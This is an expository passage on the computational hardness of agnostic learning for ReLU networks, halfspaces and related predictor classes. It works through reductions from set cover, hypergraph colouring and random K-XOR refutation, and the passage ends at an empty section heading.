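# Hardness of agnostic learning with ReLU networks and other restricted predictor classes

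## What agnostic learning asks and what the learner is compared with

Agnostic learning is a problem in computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn from data in a reasonable time. The learner receives labelled examples and must return a predictor that does nearly as well as the best one in a fixed class, such as small neural networks. It can't assume anything about how the labels were produced, so even the best predictor in the class may be poor. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built up evidence that no fast algorithm can do this in general, even for the class of single neurons. Theorists who study how gradient descent trains networks instead compare the learner with the Bayes risk, the lowest error that any predictor can reach, and some of their results are encouraging. Because the benchmarks differ, comparing the two sets of results requires care with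 definitions.

### Examples, losses and predictor classes

An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and y is a label. For a spam filter, x might hold word counts and y might record whether the message was spam. All examples come independently from one probability distribution, which the learner does not know. After seeing N examples, the learner outputs a predictor h, whose quality is measured by how well it predicts on fresh examples from the same distribution.

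A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. Misclassification loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Squared loss is (h(x) − y)² and suits real-valued labels. Logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·h(x))), where y is +1 or −1. It is near 0 when the score h(x) has the correct sign and a large magnitude, and it is large when the score has the wrong sign and a large magnitude. The misclassification rate is piecewise constant in the predictor's parameters, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gradient descent cannot use it. Logistic loss is smooth, and practitioners minimise it as a surrogate. For any loss, the risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the N training examples.

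The predictor classes here are geometrically simple. A halfspace labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, w·x − t), which is zero on one side of a hyperplane and grows linearly on the other. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network outputs a weighted sum of k ReLUs.

### The agnostic goal

Agnostic learning builds on Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. In Valiant's model, some function in a known class labels every example correctly. For any distribution of inputs, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a predictor with error at most ε. Repeating the run and keeping the predictor that does best on fresh data makes δ tiny with little extra data and computation,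 so we mostly leave δ out of the discussion.

Real data rarely come with a guarantee that a simple rule produced the labels. People who apply machine learning search a limited set of predictors for the best available approximation, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) set out to give that practice a theory in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*. They built on David Haussler's 1992 decision-theoretic model, which dealt with the number of examples a learner needs, and studied the computing time. They chose the word "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the algorithm's designer no longer assumes that the data have a simple explanation.

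Once the labels may be anything, "error at most ε" is no longer a sensible demand, and the learner needs a standard of comparison. Kearns and colleagues called it the touchstone class. Write OPT for the lowest risk that any member of the class achieves on the given distribution. An agnostic learner with an additive guarantee returns, with high probability, an h satisfying

R(h) ≤ OPT + ε,

and an efficient one does so with time and examples polynomial in d and 1/ε. The definition has barely changed since: Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, ask for a classifier competitive with the member of the class least likely to mispredict a new label.

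A constant-factor guarantee is weaker, requiring only that R(h) ≤ C·OPT + ε for some fixed constant C. The 1994 paper already gives guarantees of this form, as a by-product of algorithms that tolerate a small rate of maliciously corrupted examples. Their usefulness depends on OPT. With C = 3 and a best halfspace that errs 1% of the time, the learner may err about 3% of the time, which is useful. If the best halfspace errs 20% of the time, the same guarantee permits an error rate of about 60%, which is worse than random guessing.

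With unlimited computing time the additive goal is usually within reach. The learner can simply pick the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. Suppose N is large enough that, for every predictor in the class, the empirical risk lies within ε/3 of the true risk. For halfspaces a number polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough. Let ĥ be the empirical minimiser, R̂ the empirical risk, and f a member of the class whose true risk is within ε/3 of OPT. Then

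R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/3 ≤ R̂(f) + ε/3 ≤ R(f) + 2ε/3 ≤ OPT + ε.

Finding ĥ is the difficult step. Trying every halfspace or every setting of a network's weights takes time exponential in d, and the hardness results concern whether a much faster algorithm exists.

### What the labels may do

How hard the task is depends heavily on what the learner may assume about the labels. The assumptions form a ladder.

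In the realizable case, some predictor in the class fits the labels exactly, so OPT is zero. Halfspaces are easy to learn in this case. As Servedio explains, each labelled point gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities. When a few wrong labels make the inequalities contradictory, linear programming shows only that no solution exists, which does not help find the halfspace that violates the fewest inequalities.

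In the conditional-mean model, the label at each input is random, and its average, as a function of the input, belongs to the class. For binary labels this is the p-concept (probabilistic concept) model of Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, whose leading example is a weather forecast. A meteorologist measures pressure and wind and announces a 70% chance of rain, and the next day it either rains or does not. The learner sees the measurements and whether it rained, but not the 70%. It may aim to predict the outcome or to recover the probability itself, which is harder. If its estimate is within γ of the true probability on all but a fraction ε of inputs, then predicting rain whenever the estimate is at least one half gives an error rate within ε + 2γ of the best possible.

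Noise of this kind often reflects missing information. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which the true label is 1 when x₁ and a hidden variable w₁ are both 1, or when x₂ and a hidden variable w₂ are both 1. Each hidden variable equals 1 with probability 0.4. For a learner who sees only x₁ and x₂, the best prediction is "x₁ and x₂", not the "x₁ or x₂" one might guess, because the label is 1 in 64% of cases when both visible variables are 1 but only 40% when just one is.

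The agnostic setting makes no assumption about the label noise. The labels need not even be random, since they may follow a fixed rule outside the class. The setting can still be viewed as corruption, where the best predictor in the class is the truth and an adversary who has seen the inputs changes the labels on an OPT fraction of the data. Kearns and colleagues made this connection precise by showing that an efficient agnostic learner that outputs a member of its own class yields a PAC learner that tolerates malicious errors at a rate proportional to ε. Such learners exist for only very limited classes.

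Assumptions about the inputs are a separate choice. A distribution-free learner must work for every distribution of x, including adversarial ones. Much recent work instead assumes that x is drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and leaves the labels arbitrary. Algorithms can then exploit the symmetry of the Gaussian, and an adversary can no longer encode a hard problem in the positions of the inputs.

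Finally, a proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any function that a computer can evaluate quickly. This extra freedom can matter a great deal. A learner may reasonably use a network with ten thousand units to compete with the best ten-unit network, and a theorem that rules out only ten-unit outputs does not show that this is hard.

### What a hardness proof shows

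An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody can yet prove that tasks like these have no efficient algorithm, so hardness proofs are conditional and work by reduction. They start with a problem P that researchers already believe to be intractable and give a fast procedure for turning any instance of P into a set of labelled examples, so that a good predictor for the examples reveals the answer to the instance. A fast learner would then give a fast algorithm for P.

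In a reduction by Kearns and colleagues, for example, the problem P is minimum set cover. Given some objects and d sets, the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every object. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP. The predictors are conjunctions, rules such as "x₁ and x₄ and x₇ are all 1", and the inputs are strings of d bits, one per set.

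- For each object there is a negative example, with a 0 in the position of every set that contains the object and a 1 elsewhere. (Each object lies in at least two sets, so there are at least two zeros.)
- For each set there is a positive example with a single 0, in that set's position. These examples carry very little probability.
- The all-ones string is a positive example and carries half the probability.

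Adding the variable x_j to the conjunction makes it correctly reject every object in the j-th set, but also wrongly reject that set's own positive example, which adds a small error. A conjunction that rejects all the objects therefore corresponds to a cover, and its error is proportional to the number of sets in the cover. Kearns and colleagues set ε to half the probability of one such positive example, so even one set more than the minimum would exceed the allowed error. An efficient proper agnostic learner for conjunctions would solve set cover, and every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe.

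An example is labelled positive if at most one of its bits is 0, and the theorem holds even when the learner knows this rule. The difficulty lies entirely in optimisation, in finding the best conjunction for the data. An improper learner avoids this difficulty because the rule is itself a halfspace, which checks whether the bits sum to at least d − 1. That halfspace has zero error, and linear programming would find one that fits just as well.

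Kearns and colleagues also gave a hardness argument that applies even to improper learners. If the labels follow a disjunction of conjunctions, known as a DNF formula, then some single conjunction predicts them slightly better than chance. An agnostic learner for conjunctions would match that accuracy on any distribution, and boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, would then produce a highly accurate predictor. So agnostic learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as ordinary PAC learning of DNF formulas. That problem has been open since 1984, and the fastest distribution-free algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of d.

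The two reductions rule out different sets of learners and use different assumptions. Servedio notes that the hardness of learning with a particular form of output can rest on worst-case assumptions like P ≠ NP, which require only that some instances be hard. Results that rule out every efficient learner have generally needed stronger, average-case assumptions like those used in cryptography, which require randomly generated instances to be hard too.

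### The Bayes risk and the squared loss

The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any measurable function achieves on the given distribution, regardless of the function's size, its computing time or whether it belongs to the class. Measurability excludes only pathological functions. Since every function in the class is a candidate, the Bayes risk never exceeds OPT for the same loss. For misclassification, the best rule predicts the more likely label at each input, and its error comes only from the randomness that remains in the label once the input is known.

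For squared loss there is an exact formula connecting the two benchmarks. Let g(x) be the conditional mean, the average label at input x, and let V = E[(y − g(x))²] be the variance of the labels around it. Take any predictor h and write y − h(x) as (y − g(x)) + (g(x) − h(x)). Squaring and averaging gives

R(h) = E[(y − g(x))²] + 2·E[(y − g(x))(g(x) − h(x))] + E[(g(x) − h(x))²].

The middle term vanishes. At a fixed input x the factor g(x) − h(x) is a constant, and y − g(x) averages to zero by the definition of g. Writing ‖g − h‖² for the last term, the mean squared distance between the two functions, leaves

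R(h) = V + ‖g − h‖².

No choice of h affects V, and choosing h = g removes the other term, so V is the Bayes risk. Minimising over a class instead gives

OPT = V + A,

where A is the squared distance from g to the nearest member of the class. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, uses this decomposition to treat noisy labels and a badly fitting class as separate sources of error. It also puts the ladder of label assumptions into numbers:

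| Labels | V | A | Benchmarks under squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | 0 | 0 | OPT and the Bayes risk are both 0 |
| Conditional-mean model | any value | 0 | OPT equals the Bayes risk |
| Arbitrary | any value | any value | OPT exceeds the Bayes risk by A |

On the lower two rungs, competing with the class is therefore the same as competing with every function. The two goals differ only when g lies outside the class. The additive agnostic goal is then ‖g − h‖² ≤ A + ε, so the squared distance between h and g may exceed A by at most ε.

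The formula also shows a weakness of constant-factor guarantees, which multiply the noise as well as the misfit. If the noise V is 0.1 and the misfit A is 0.01, then OPT is 0.11, and a factor of 2 permits a risk of 0.22. The predictor's squared distance from g can then be 0.12, twelve times that of the best member of the class. Zheng's agnostic bound for Gaussian inputs avoids this by multiplying only A, though by a factor that grows with k.

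### A worked example: XOR with noisy labels

Suppose the input is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1). The clean label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two coordinates, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Each time an example appears, its label flips with probability 10%.

The Bayes rule outputs the XOR and errs only when a flip occurs, 10% of the time. No halfspace can compute XOR. Labeling (1,0) and (0,1) positive requires w₁ − t ≥ 0 and w₂ − t ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ − 2t ≥ 0. Labeling (0,0) and (1,1) negative requires −t < 0 and w₁ + w₂ − t < 0, so w₁ + w₂ − 2t < 0, which is a contradiction. This is the smallest case of a theorem by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, recounted by Servedio, that a polynomial whose sign gives the parity of d bits must have degree at least d. A halfspace is the sign of a polynomial of degree 1.

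A halfspace can get at most three corners right, for instance by predicting 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2. Its error is 10% on those three corners and 90% on the fourth. The total error is ¾ × 10% + ¼ × 90% = 30%, so OPT for halfspaces is 30%, while the Bayes risk is 10%.

A similar gap arises for a single ReLU unit under squared loss. The conditional mean g is 0.9 at the two corners with clean label 1 and 0.1 at the others, and V is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Checking each possible set of corners on which the unit is active shows that its best output is the constant 0.5. This differs from g by 0.4 at every corner, so A = 0.16 and OPT = 0.25. Two units remove the gap, since max(0, 0.8(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1) − 1.6·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 when the coordinates sum to 0, 1 and 2. The same data therefore count as having arbitrary noise for the class of single units but only conditional-mean noise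 for the class of two-unit networks.

With four corners, the problem is computationally easy because a learner only has to estimate g at each one. With d bits there are 2^d corners, and a learner with a realistic amount of data will not see most of them.

In the XOR example, an agnostic learner for halfspaces succeeds with an error of 30%, while a learner that competes with the Bayes risk must get down to 10%. Any predictor within ε of the Bayes risk is also within ε of OPT for every class, so agnostic learning cannot be the harder goal when both face the same distributions and the same limits on time and data. Yet Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) write that competing with the Bayes risk "simplifies many aspects of the learning task". They call agnostic learning only "ostensibly more modest" and point to the computational and statistical obstructions it meets. Their paper, *Early-stopped neural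 networks are consistent*, contains a proof that gradient descent with early stopping can bring a ReLU network arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. Agnostic learning can be harder than this only if the two goals are studied under different distributions or different limits on time and data.

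## NP-hardness of fitting ReLU units to a given data set

The most direct evidence that agnostic learning is hard comes from fitting a network to a given data set, with no unseen data. Given N labelled points, a number of hidden units k and a threshold, the problem is to decide whether any ReLU network with k hidden units has a total loss on those points at or below the threshold. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) states this yes-or-no version of training, which suits complexity theory because the standard complexity classes consist of yes-or-no questions. An algorithm that found the best weights would immediately answer the yes-or-no question, so if this question is hard, finding the weights is hard too.

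Hardness of training implies hardness of proper agnostic learning. If the distribution is uniform on the N training points, then the risk of a network is its average training loss, and OPT is the lowest average training loss that k units can reach. A proper learner with a small enough ε must then return weights whose loss is close to OPT, so a fast proper learner would also be a fast training algorithm.

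### From set cover to a single ReLU

Theorems from the late 1980s show that training small networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, is NP-hard. Some later papers cited them for ReLUs as well, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that they could not see how the ReLU case would follow. In 2018 two groups independently proved that fitting even one ReLU under squared loss is NP-hard. Manurangsi and Reichman, in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, reduced from set cover. Dey, Wang and Xie, in *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, reduced from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total. The 2020 paper incorporates the set-cover proof, which is short enough to work through on an example.

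In a small example, there are four objects, 1 to 4, and three sets, A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. The smallest cover consists of A and C. The reduction turns this problem into nine data points with five coordinates each. Three coordinates correspond to the sets, and the other two act as constants because the unit in the proof has no threshold t. The small positive number η is 0.01/M² for M sets, so about 0.001 here.

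| Point | A | B | C | Constant 1 | Constant 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | η |
| Set B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | η |
| Set C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | η |
| Anchor 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchor 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | η |

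Call the five weights a, b, c, u and v, in the order of the columns.

- The unit fits the two anchors exactly only if u = 1 and v = η.
- On the point for object 2 it then outputs max(0, a + b + 1). The label is 0, so a + b must be −1 or less, which means that at least one of the sets containing object 2 needs a clearly negative weight.
- On the point for set A it outputs max(0, a + η), and the label is η, so a perfect fit needs a = 0. A clearly negative a switches the unit off there and costs η².

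A cover therefore gives a weight of −1 to every set in the cover and 0 to the rest. The cover {A, C} gives a = c = −1 and b = 0. These weights fit seven of the nine points exactly and miss the points for A and C by η each, so the total error is 2η².

It remains to check that no other weights give a lower error, for instance by making every set's weight slightly negative. Suppose the total error is at most tη², with t no larger than M. Then u is at least 0.9 and v is at most 0.2/M, since a larger deviation at either anchor would by itself give an error above tη². Call a set chosen if its weight lies below −v. The unit outputs 0 on the point of every chosen set and has error η² there, so there are at most t chosen sets. They also form a cover. If some object lay in no chosen set, the weights of the sets containing it would add up to at least −0.2, so the unit would output at least 0.7 on that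 object's point, and the error there would be at least 0.49, which exceeds tη². The lowest possible total error is therefore exactly η² times the size of the smallest cover, so a fast algorithm for finding the best ReLU would also solve set cover quickly.

This works because the ReLU is flat on one side. Once a is below −η, lowering it further does not increase the error at the point for A, so each set is in effect either included or excluded. With a linear unit, that error would keep growing as a fell, and ordinary least squares would find the best weights.

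The proof that agnostically fitting one ReLU is NP-hard also needs labels that no ReLU fits exactly. If some ReLU fits all the points, linear programming finds the weights in polynomial time, because each positive label y gives an equation w·x = y and each zero label gives an inequality w·x ≤ 0.

Finding a ReLU whose squared error is within a constant factor of the minimum is also NP-hard. Set cover is NP-hard to approximate within a factor proportional to the logarithm of its size, and the reduction from set cover carries this hardness over to the squared error of a ReLU. Goel and colleagues raise the factor to (dN)^(1/poly(log log(dN))), which outgrows every power of log(dN), by encoding circuits of AND and OR gates instead of sets. No proper learner that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε can guarantee a constant-factor approximation on arbitrary inputs unless every problem in NP has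 a fast randomised algorithm.

### Running time against accuracy, and the gap between proper and improper learners

In the set-cover instances, each extra set in the cover adds only η² = 10⁻⁴/M⁴ to the total error, so a learner allowed a fixed error of, say, ε = 0.1 does not need to distinguish good covers from bad ones. To study coarser accuracy, Goel and colleagues restrict the inputs and weights to length at most 1 and the labels to the range from −1 to 1. They give a proper algorithm for one ReLU whose running time is 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in d and N. It draws a sample of about 1/ε² points, tries every split of them into points where the unit is active and points where it is off, and solves a convex least-squares problem for each split. This takes polynomial time for any fixed ε, so the hardness of a single bounded ReLU lies in how fast the running time grows as ε shrinks.

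The same paper gives a matching lower bound, showing that no proper algorithm that works for all ε runs in time 2^(o(1/ε²)) times a polynomial. The reduction starts from the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for s vertices of a graph with as many edges among them as possible. Each vertex gets a coordinate, and the intended solution puts weight 1/√s on the s selected vertices and 0 elsewhere. One group of data points makes the error lower for weights of this form. In another group, each point represents an edge, and the unit's output is positive only if both ends of the edge are selected. These edge points all have label 1, and the unit's output on them is far below 1 for any allowed weights, so the selection with the most edges has the lowest error.

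The exponent comes from those unreachable labels. When a label is 1 and the output z is near 0, the squared error is about 1 − 2z, so an output that is off by δ changes the error by about 2δ, compared with only δ² when the labels are consistent. Searching for weights accurate to within δ takes time of roughly 2^(1/δ²), so the exponent is 1/ε² for arbitrary labels and only about 1/ε for consistent ones.

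In 2017 Goel, Kanade, Klivans and Thaler gave an improper learner for a single bounded ReLU that runs in time 2^(O(1/ε)) · poly(d). At ε = 1/log d this is polynomial in d, whereas the lower bound implies that every proper learner needs superpolynomial time, at least d^(Ω(log d)). The improper learner's running time is proved without assumptions, but the lower bound rests on a hypothesis introduced in the 2020 paper, that approximating the densest subgraph within any constant factor takes time exponential in the number of vertices. Goel and colleagues think that refuting this hypothesis would take an algorithmic breakthrough, but it has been studied for much less time than P ≠ NP.

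### Two or more units with consistent labels

Fitting two ReLU units to a data set is NP-hard even when some two-unit network fits every label, and the same holds for every fixed number of units above two. The core of the proof is a 1998 reduction by Van Vu from the problem of colouring vertices red or blue so that none of the given groups of vertices is all one colour.

The network has a red unit and a blue unit, each with one weight per vertex. For every vertex there is a data point with a single 1, at that vertex's coordinate, and the label 1. To fit this point, at least one unit must have a positive weight at the vertex, and the vertex takes that unit's colour. For every group there is a point with 1s at the group's coordinates and the label 0. Both units must output 0 there, so neither can have positive weights at every vertex in the group, and the group is not all one colour. Conversely,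 a valid colouring gives a perfect fit in which each vertex has weight 1 in the unit of its own colour and a large negative weight in the other. Goel and colleagues add points that force the network to add the two outputs, since it could otherwise subtract one from the other and fit the data even when no valid colouring exists. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) proves a similar theorem for networks whose output is itself a ReLU.

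When a perfect fit exists, OPT and the Bayes risk are both zero, so the difficulty comes from requiring the answer to have exactly k units, not from noise or the choice of benchmark. Allowing a multiplicative approximation factor does not make the problem easier, since any multiple of zero is zero.

### Inputs in the plane and irrational weights

The reductions so far need many input dimensions. When d and k are both fixed, a 2018 algorithm by Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee finds the exact optimum in time polynomial in N. A hyperplane can split N points in only about N^d ways, so the algorithm tries every combination of splits for the k units and solves a convex problem for each. Its running time is about 2^k·N^(dk), which is impractical for large k. Froese and Hertrich showed that deciding whether k units can fit the data perfectly is NP-hard even with d = 2 when k is part of the input,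 so no algorithm for this problem runs in time polynomial in both N and k unless P = NP.

The reduction is built from "levees", functions made from four ReLUs that equal 1 along a straight strip of the plane and slope down to 0 on both sides. The data points force each levee to run at one of a few angles, so its angle represents a discrete choice. Together, the levees encode a logic problem in which every clause must contain exactly one true variable.

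Less is known about constant-size networks with more layers. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) extended the polynomial-time result to every constant-size ReLU network in which each hidden unit feeds into just one other unit. They describe the case of arbitrary constant-size networks as wide open.

For some architectures, training is probably harder than the problems in NP. A yes-answer to an NP question has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, such as the list of sets in a cover. The class ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals") contains the questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The solution may be irrational, as with x² = 2, so writing it out may not give a short exact certificate. *The Existential Theory of the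 Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) explains that ∃ℝ contains all of NP and that the two could be equal, though most researchers doubt it.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, but their networks had linear units and connections chosen to make training difficult. The same networks would be easy to train if they were fully connected. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved the same hardness for ordinary fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. These networks can fit some data sets of whole numbers perfectly, but only with irrational weights. The second output is essential, because the training problem is in NP when there is only one output,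 as in all the agnostic learning predictor classes described so far.

The step from NP to ∃ℝ matters little in practice. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) find that training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete, and so no harder than set cover, when the weights are fractions with a limited number of digits, as they must be on any computer. Abrahamsen and colleagues also left open whether reaching OPT + ε, which is what agnostic learning requires, is as hard as reaching the exact optimum.

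### Halfspaces, conjunctions and decision trees

For halfspaces, even much coarser accuracy is NP-hard to achieve. Always predicting the more common label is right on at least half of the examples. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some conjunction is right on 99% of them. The same holds for any constants closer to 50% and 100%. Conjunctions are halfspaces, so the theorem covers proper learning of both classes. Earlier work had shown that getting within a factor of 84/85 of the best halfspace's accuracy is NP-hard, and two groups then independently proved the 51% result for the case where the near-perfect predictor is a halfspace rather than a conjunction.

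The proof starts from label cover, an NP-hard problem about assigning mutually consistent labels to the vertices of a graph. It generates random positive and negative examples so that the averages of all products of up to four coordinates agree. If a halfspace spreads its weight thinly over many coordinates, its score is a sum of many small contributions, and its distribution is nearly the same for positive and negative examples. A halfspace that does better than chance must therefore put large weights on a few coordinates, which can be used to find a good solution of the label-cover instance.

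This hardness also depends on the dimension. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (Eden, Glinskih and Raskhodnikova, 2025) notes that proper agnostic learners for halfspaces in the plane run in time close to 1/ε², about the time needed to read the examples. In d dimensions, the best running time it reports is about 1/ε^d.

Decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and branch on the result, are hard to learn properly even without noise. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) showed this in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* for learners that can request the label of any input. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) extends the hardness to learners that only have to beat chance by a small margin, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Both theorems concern worst-case inputs. When the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the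 query algorithm in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) learns decision trees both properly and agnostically. Much of the difficulty can therefore come from the input distribution.

### What a lookup table does to these proofs

Goel and colleagues call their data sets "pathological" because they exist to encode combinatorial puzzles. The data sets are also easy to predict. A reduction of this kind produces a polynomial number of points and uses the uniform distribution over them, so an improper learner can draw enough examples to see nearly every point and store the labels in a table. In the set-cover example, the table has nine rows and zero error, while the best ReLU has a total error of 2η². The table is the Bayes predictor, so an improper learner can find the best possible predictor quickly on the same distribution that makes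 proper learning NP-hard.

A ReLU network with at least as many units as data points can fit any labels exactly, provided the inputs are distinct. Some direction gives the N inputs N different projections, and a piecewise linear function of the projection can pass through all N labels. Each ReLU adds one bend, so N units are enough, and solving for their weights one after another takes polynomial time. Hardness theorems of this kind therefore apply only to networks with k < N units.

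The NP-hardness results apply to gradient descent on a small network. If the trained network has the same k units as the benchmark class, its output belongs to the class, so gradient descent cannot find the best fit on every data set in polynomial time, whatever the step size or starting point, unless NP has fast randomised algorithms. The results do not apply to a network with m units, where m is much larger than k, because its output is compared with the best fit in the class but need not belong to the class.

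NP-hardness probably cannot rule out efficient improper learning, in which the learner may output any efficient predictor, such as a wide network. Goel and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that if hardness of improper learning could be based on P ≠ NP alone, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse. Few complexity theorists expect this. A proof that rules out improper learning needs inputs that a learner cannot memorise and, very likely, an average-case assumption.

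## Average-case reductions that rule out every efficient learner on arbitrary inputs

To rule out every improper learner, including the lookup table, a reduction has to produce so many labelled points that a polynomial-time learner reads only a tiny fraction of them and must predict the rest. Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz developed a method for this in 2014. Later work using it gives strong evidence that no efficient learner of any kind can compete with the best halfspace or the best single ReLU on arbitrary inputs.

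### From a learner to a test for structure

The method turns a learner into a test that distinguishes two kinds of data set. In a structured data set, some halfspace misclassifies at most a small fraction η of the points. In a scattered data set, each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the inputs.

Suppose a learner runs in time d^a and has error at most 1/2 − 1/d^c whenever some halfspace has error at most η. This guarantee is weak, since with d = 1,000 and c = 1 it allows an error rate of 49.9%. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2016) builds a test from such a learner.

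1. Take m = d^(2a+2c) labelled points and let the learner draw its examples at random from them.
2. Measure the error of the learner's predictor on all m points.
3. Answer "structured" if the error is at most 1/2 − 1/d^c and "scattered" if it is higher.

If the data set is structured, the uniform distribution over its points satisfies the learner's condition, so the error is low and the test answers correctly. If it is scattered, the learner's output is determined by the at most d^a bits it reads, counting both the examples and its own random choices, so it has at most 2^(d^a) possible predictors. Each one matches the coin-toss labels on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/d^c of the points with probability at most e^(−2m/d^(2c)) = e^(−2d^(2a)). By a union bound over all 2^(d^a) predictors, the probability that any of them does this well is negligible.

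The argument applies to any predictor, whether a halfspace, a deep network or a table of stored examples. The table would cover at most a fraction d^(−a−2c) of the points. So if no efficient test works on data sets of every polynomial size, no efficient learner exists. It remains to find a source of structured data sets that are hard to distinguish from scattered ones.

### Daniely's theorem for halfspaces

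Daniely's reduction starts from the problem of refuting random K-XOR formulas. Such a formula has n variables, each +1 or −1, and a list of constraints. Each constraint picks K variables, negates some of them and requires the product of the K resulting values to be +1. When the constraints are random and far outnumber the variables, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. Refuting a random formula, in the strong sense used here, means recognising that no assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of its constraints.

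When η = 0, the constraints are linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves them efficiently. For any constant η > 0, the best known efficient algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints. Daniely assumes that, for some constants b > 0 and η < 1/2 and for every K, no efficient algorithm succeeds with n^(b·√K·log K) constraints, which is far fewer than n^(K/2) when K is large.

The reduction treats each constraint as an input and each assignment as a predictor that outputs the product of the constraint's K values. At first every label is +1, so the reduction tosses a coin for each constraint and, on heads, negates the constraint's first value and changes its label to −1. An assignment fits the new label exactly when it satisfies the original constraint. If the formula is random, the new labels are independent coin tosses.

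These predictors are parities, and the target class consists of halfspaces. Each of the K values is linear in a suitable encoding of the constraint, so their sum s is too. This sum determines how many of the values are −1, and therefore their product. By Minsky and Papert's theorem, a polynomial that always gives the right parity needs degree at least K, which is too high. But the polynomial only has to be right on typical sums, and the sum of K random signs is rarely far from 0.

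When K = 10,000, the sum has a standard deviation of 100 and lies between −300 and 300 about 99.7% of the time. It takes only 301 different values in that range, so a polynomial of degree 300 can match the product on all of them. Making every product of up to 300 input coordinates a separate coordinate turns this polynomial into a halfspace in a dimension d of roughly n^300. Current algorithms need about n^5000 constraints, so they cannot distinguish a data set of n^4800 points, or d^16, from a scattered one. With K = 100, the same calculation gives fewer than d^2 points. Raising K increases the number of points beyond any fixed power of d, as the test requires.

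The proof needs two more steps. A structured formula might contain constraints whose sums are not typical, so the reduction first checks that small groups of variables appear about as often as they would in a random formula, and declares the formula non-random if they do not. If the fraction η in the assumption is large, say 0.3, the reduction then shuffles the constraints, bundles them, and labels each bundle by majority. With 101 constraints in a bundle, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. A halfspace can compute this majority by adding the polynomials for the separate constraints.

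Under Daniely's assumption, no efficient learner achieves error 1/2 − 1/d^c for any constant c, even when the inputs are strings of ±1 bits and the best halfspace's error, OPT, is an arbitrarily small constant. This also rules out constant-factor guarantees, since a factor of 10 would turn an OPT of 1% into an error of about 10%. If the XOR assumption also holds when K grows as a power of log n, the theorem covers distributions with OPT as low as 2^(−(log d)^(1−ν)) for any small ν > 0, which tends to zero as d grows. Earlier hardness results for improper learners ruled out only the additive guarantee and left open whether an efficient learner could err 1.001 times as often as the best halfspace. The best distribution-free algorithm that Daniely cites beats guessing only when OPT is at most about (log d)/d.

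### One ReLU or sigmoid under squared loss

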